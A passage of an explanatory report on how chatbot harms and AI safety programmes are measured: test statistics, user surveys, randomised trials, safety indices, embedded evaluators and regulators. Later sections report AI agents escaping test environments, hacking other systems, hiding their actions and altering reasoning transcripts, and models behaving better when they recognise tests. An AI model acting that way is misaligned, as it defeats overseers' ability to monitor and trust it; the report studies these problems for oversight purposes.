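| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

The right-hand column gives upper limits, and the true numbers could be zero. The limits hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real conversations, and tests usually meet neither condition.

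Testers often write a few hundred situations and have a computer reword each one many times. If 10,000 tests consist of 200 situations in 50 versions each, and the model responds the same way to every version of a situation, the testers have effectively run only 200 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises to 1.5%, or 1.5 million failures.

Test conversations are also seldom a random sample of real ones. Companies have privacy reasons not to copy real conversations, so staff or other models write imitations. These are often shorter and clearer than real conversations, in which a user may mention a lost job on Monday and ask about pills on Thursday. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. OpenAI's tests can instead overstate failures, because staff deliberately picked hard cases. The updated GPT-5 failed 9% of the suicide test,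 but it did not necessarily fail 9% of the people who talked to it about suicide.

Even a random sample can miss a serious problem if it is confined to a small share of conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is long and emotional, and the chatbot fails in 5% of those and never in any other. Across 100 million conversations, it would fail 5,000 times. A random sample of 10,000 would include only about ten of the long conversations, and testers would have a 60% chance of seeing no failures.

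The testers would do better to run all 10,000 tests on long, emotional conversations. A clean result would then imply at most about 30 failures among the 100,000 conversations in that group. This is the best argument for OpenAI's hard tests. To use them this way, a company has to know how common the hard cases are, so it also needs rates from live conversations. It must still assume that the other 99.9% of conversations are safe, and it can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

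### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

Showing that a safeguard often fails takes far fewer tests than showing that it almost never fails. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which is meant to notify parents about dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s. The chatbot refused explicit sexual role play, but when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, no parent got an alert.

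If 13 independent accounts produce no alerts, the true alert rate for accounts like these is below about 21%, with 95% confidence, which is too low for parents to rely on. OpenAI replied that accounts may take hours to link, so the testers may have finished before the alerts were active. According to Geo News, Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI could settle the dispute by publishing how long linking takes and how often alerts reach parents in time.

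### Asking users how they are

Surveys can cover parts of a person's life that never come up in a chat. For *Wellbeing and AI use*, published on December 2, 2026, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again about six months later. It asked about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and compared the answers with records of the users' Claude use.

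How much people used Claude had little to do with their wellbeing, which was more closely linked to what Anthropic calls intentionality, meaning how deliberately people use AI and how well they feel they control it. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the full 47-page report, gives the strongest correlation as 0.36, between intentionality and self-knowledge. Intentionality therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge between people (0.36 squared). Both scores are self-reported, and someone who feels in charge of their life may give high answers to both sets of questions.

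Of the four measures, only people's sense of their own capability changed significantly over the six months, falling from 4.21 to 4.12. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, it fell by 0.27, three times as much. A quarter of that age group reported that some of their skills had declined, compared with 7% of people aged 45 or over. Yet 80% of those interviewed about their skills said they had improved one or learned a new one. These findings are compatible because 69% of the new skills depended on AI. A young programmer may produce better software than before and still doubt whether they could write it without AI.

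Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering result about its own customers, but the survey cannot show that Claude caused the fall. It had no comparison group of people without AI, and a bad job market could also have made young people feel less capable. More than 70% of the original respondents were missing from the follow-up, and those who felt worst may have been the least likely to answer.

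### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots?

Many surveys find that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, but this alone shows very little about cause. Suppose a town has 1,000 lonely people and 9,000 others, and using a chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. If six in ten of the lonely people use one heavily because they want company, and two in ten of the others do, loneliness will still be more common among heavy users than among everyone else.

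Suppose lonely people are more likely to use a chatbot heavily, but the chatbot doesn't make anyone lonely. Of 10,000 people, 2,400 are heavy users, and 600 of them (25%) are lonely. Among the other 7,600 people, 400 (about 5%) are lonely. Heavy users are nearly five times as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot didn't cause it. The same pattern could appear if the chatbot helped. If it ended loneliness for a fifth of the lonely heavy users, 20% of heavy users would still be lonely, almost four times the rate among everyone else.

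Most children surveyed for Common Sense Media said they used chatbots for homework and when they were stressed, lonely or anxious, and NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the way they used chatbots was linked to their mental health. If children turn to chatbots because they are unhappy, researchers should expect such a link even if the chatbots do no harm.

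Following the same people over time helps researchers see which change came first. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which use of social chatbots predicted loneliness and loneliness predicted use. This suggests that each increases the other, though something else, such as a divorce, could have caused both. Moen, who writes for an app company, also describes short experiments in which one session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A chatbot may well reduce someone's loneliness for an evening but increase it over a year.

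### Trials that can show the cause

Deciding at random who uses a chatbot is the direct way to separate its effects on users from differences in who chooses to use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to two groups, asking one to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have been about equally lonely at the start.

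The 14-day group was less lonely at the end (an estimated effect of −0.10). Two weeks after people could use AI again, the effect was −0.16. The group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Both effects on loneliness are small, and the evidence is only moderately strong. If giving up AI made no difference, about 3 in 100 trials would still produce an effect at least as large as the first one.

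Surprisingly, 84.4% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not for company. Without AI, some asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to the chatbot. A company that looked only for emotional conversations would miss this effect, because a single chat about a spreadsheet doesn't look harmful.

The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the amount of use hardly mattered. But heavy and light users differ in many ways, and Anthropic's comparison could miss a small harm if heavy users are also busier or more successful at work. The trial also has weaknesses. Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have made a special effort to see friends. It lasted only two weeks, and a full account would have to include what people lost, such as help with their work.

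Like the MIT trial, this one was too small to study rare problems. If a design change halved the rate of heightened attachment, from 0.15% to 0.075%, researchers would need about 31,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that size is beyond most universities, but it would involve fewer than one in 14,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

OpenAI could run a six-month randomised trial with volunteers. It would be wrong to give anyone a version that staff expected to do harm, but OpenAI could offer a random half of the volunteers a change that might help, such as more frequent encouragement to call a friend. Researchers would ask all the volunteers about loneliness, sleep and time with other people at the start and end of the trial, even if they had stopped using ChatGPT. They would also report the results separately for people who were lonely at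 the start, since a chatbot may help or harm them the most.

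## How do outsiders check whether safety programmes work?

Most figures on user harm come from the companies that make the products. An outsider who wants to check a safety programme can look for evidence of four different things. Suppose a company has a rule that its chatbot must ask for a child's weight before suggesting a dose of paracetamol. The outsider could check that:

1. the policy exists, because the company has published the rule
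2. the company followed it, by testing each new version against the rule before release
3. the safeguard works, because parents who use the chatbot arrive at a safe dose
4. harm fell, because fewer children were given too much.

Each of these can be true even if the next is false. For example, the company might faithfully test every version and still leave children at risk because some parents enter the weight in pounds.

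A fall in harm is the hardest result to show. Suppose a region records 400 accidental overdoses a year, and ten of them follow a chatbot's advice. A safeguard that halved those ten would prevent five overdoses, but chance moves the yearly total by about 20 (the square root of 400). Nobody would notice the improvement unless hospitals asked whether a chatbot was involved.

| Check | Policy exists | Company followed it | Safeguard works | Harm fell |
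|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and transparency indices | Yes | Partly, from what companies publish | A little, from public benchmarks | No |
| Studies of kept promises | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Evaluators inside a company | Yes | Yes, within the agreed scope | Yes, within the agreed scope | No |
| Outside tests of a released product | No | No | Yes | No |
| Regulators and courts | Yes | Yes, if they obtain internal documents | Sometimes | They examine past harm, seldom trends |
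| Randomised trials and repeated surveys | No | No | Partly | Yes, for harms that are common enough |

### Two indices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected public documents, news reports, benchmark results and answers to a survey, which five of the nine companies completed. Seven outside experts, each covering the domains they knew best, then graded the companies from A to F. FLI averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

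| Company | Overall (A = 4.0) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F | D |
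| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The other two domains are safety frameworks and governance. "Existential safety" means preparing for extreme risks from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Every company did worse on existential safety than on sharing information.

The domains count equally, so a company that raises its grade in one of them from C to A gains 0.33 overall, which is more than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company can raise its information-sharing grade, and therefore its rank, without changing a model. One indicator in that domain gives companies credit for answering FLI's own survey. Another gives them credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures a policy opinion more than a safety practice.

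FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which is the index's main weakness. It also acknowledges that its benchmarks probably understate harm, because they leave out problems such as AI-associated psychosis and self-harm. FLI keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

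FLI stopped collecting evidence for the 2026 edition on June 3 and published it in July. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of the company's broad tests and varied outside testers. The Hugging Face breach came to light the same month. FLI could hardly have foreseen the breach, but a good grade for the range of a company's tests is clearly weak evidence that they will catch a particular danger.

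The other well-known index measures only disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by Stanford researchers and published in December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets a point for each item it discloses in enough detail, such as where its training data came from. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024.

Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers raised the standard for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and the image company Midjourney. These two scored 14 each, and without them, the average would be about 45.

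IBM scored highest, with 95, although it does not make frontier models. A company can earn points by describing a risk clearly even if it has done little to reduce it, so a high score shows little more than that outsiders have information to examine. They have the least information about how models affect society, where it would help most. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that the 13 companies share little or nothing on this subject.

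### Do companies keep their own promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so the scores are better evidence of what companies can show publicly than of whether they kept their promises. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also have scored zero.

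A company can also improve its record of keeping commitments by promising less. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. A researcher who compares each company's conduct only with its current framework would miss these changes, so a fair study has to track earlier versions too.

Reviewers can check more when they have access to private information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares the company's public August report with a private version and a lot of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

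METR (2026) had been harsher about the previous report. In May, it found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about its staff's use of its models, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. It added that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

These reviews are the closest thing to a compliance audit that any frontier company has had. They also show a limit of such audits: two careful readers of much the same evidence disagreed about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because the threshold was too vague. An auditor can determine whether staff ran a test on time, but not whether an acceleration counts as "plausible" unless the company has defined that beforehand.

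Strict compliance with safety procedures can hide danger. Japanese nuclear operators had formal procedures before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, but *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, which let known problems persist. An inspector who only checked forms would have missed those problems, which is a good argument for letting outsiders talk to staff and look at raw records.

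### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually got access to a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests come too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face breach. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether the company monitors every use of it.

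The finished model may also run under different safeguards from the model staff use. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the breach, and Anthropic's Claude models ran without their usual monitoring when they hacked three companies during tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, who concludes that published evaluations may not represent how the companies have used the models.

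Embedded assessors are meant to fill this gap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access.

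METR published its first findings three weeks later. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News. Anthropic's own threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A company that works twice as fast does not necessarily double the pace of progress, but the figure is close enough to the threshold to be relevant.

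Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is sensible, and it applies to nearly everything of interest in a report about speed. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

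METR won the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to describe what kind of evidence it was. Without this information, readers would have either blamed METR for a thin argument or put too much trust in a confident conclusion.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
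| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; separately, its monitors | Versions of the model from during the run, with its records | Its own findings, subject to redactions and possible delays |
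| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a few models, including at least one unreleased | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's in several ways. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, the kind that caused the breach. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, and Transluce can also bring complaints to it.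 This gives the committee a much-needed source of information that does not depend on management.

Under an unusual restriction, Apollo Research can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

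The assessors' independence varies too. Transluce accepts computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but no other compensation. Goodfire is harder to classify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly refused. Helping to debug a training run may well make models safer, but it is more a service to the developer than a check on the developer.

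Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord asks for less than Altman promised, so both can be right. Apollo's four months run until about March 2027, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment early that year. The resulting reports will be a better guide to the programme than its terms.

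*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The agreement is nonbinding, according to the Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm with a narrow scope and little access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings barely influence actual decisions.

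### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. This problem, called evaluation awareness, affects almost every test of a capable model, and better access does not solve it. The clue may be an implausible company name in the scenario or a tempting password left in plain view. Apollo's joint work with OpenAI has shown that such awareness changes what models do.

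Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5% of situations it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in about 1.1% of them (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%).

| Tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 96% | 0.3% | 5% |

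If a new version recognises 96% of tests, up from 80%, its score improves by almost three quarters while its real behaviour stays the same. Running more tests would not help, because the model would recognise most of those as well. The signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra therefore matter even though its scores were about as good as its predecessor's.

When a model knows it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence than its bad behaviour, because misbehaviour at least shows what the model can do. But believing that nothing is real can also make a model reckless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet by a set-up mistake. The models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Developers who test a model constantly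 may therefore overestimate or underestimate how safely it will behave outside tests.

Assessors can partly avoid the problem of models recognising tests by studying how they behave outside them. Apollo will look for attempts at subversion during OpenAI's ordinary internal use of its models, as well as in tests. It will also check whether training rewarded such behaviour, which it can do without observing an attempt. Goodfire's work on model internals could in principle show that a model has recognised a test even if the model writes nothing about it.

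Records of a model's reasoning give outside assessors limited evidence. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, said that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had tried to hide their actions and alter their reasoning transcripts. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable". An assessor who finds no sign of subversion in thousands of transcripts has some evidence that the model is safe, but should also report how often the same method detects deliberately planted subversion.

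### Regulators and courts

Embedded assessors see what a company agrees to show them. Public authorities can demand documents and testimony, and they can impose penalties.

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act covers some general-purpose models because of their capabilities, whatever their intended use. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

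Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission may have trouble establishing jurisdiction. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers tests of unreleased models. If they are right, the EU's powers do not cover the stage at which the worst incidents of 2026 took place.

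In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

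Laws against deceptive business practices give companies' voluntary safety promises some force. If a company tells customers that it runs certain safety tests before every release, and internal records show that it skipped them, the FTC could treat the statement as misleading. But lawyers may then advise companies to promise less.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

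These are allegations, and they will be difficult to prove. A court has to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to one person's death, and showing that unhappy people use it more would not settle that. Surveys have the same difficulty showing what makes chatbot users lonely. But lawsuits can bring out facts that no index could, as Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models did in *Musk v. Altman*.

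A company accused of negligence may not be able to defend itself by showing that its rivals follow the same practices. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found the owner negligent, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By that reasoning, a court could find an AI developer negligent for omitting a cheap safety test, even if no other developer ran it.

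### Has any outside check changed a release?

The clearest cases come from the US government. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 under export-control rules within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. The government later lifted the restrictions. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9.

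Both interventions changed who could use a model and when. This did not necessarily make either model safer, since a delay helps only if someone uses it to find or fix a fault. Both interventions dealt with hacking and national security, and no government held back a chatbot because it flattered people or gave parents poor medical advice.

Lawsuits have probably changed products, though the evidence is circumstantial. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. About a week later, the company announced that it would introduce parental controls within a month. OpenAI may already have been working on them, but the timing suggests that the suit at least affected the schedule.

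There is weaker evidence that the indices change what companies do. In July 2026 FLI advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely, and by November OpenAI had introduced a review at that point. However, the Hugging Face breach is a much likelier reason for the review. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is not evidence of the indices' influence either, because the company's own tests led to it.

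Embedded assessment is too new to judge, and none of the agreements gives an assessor the power to stop a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model, and both it and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to do the checking. None of the bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, by which time companies will have released several more generations of models.

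Companies could show the effect of outside checks much sooner. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic could in turn publish a reply to each finding, stating what they changed and by what date, or why they changed nothing. An assessor could then return six months later to test whether the change had worked.
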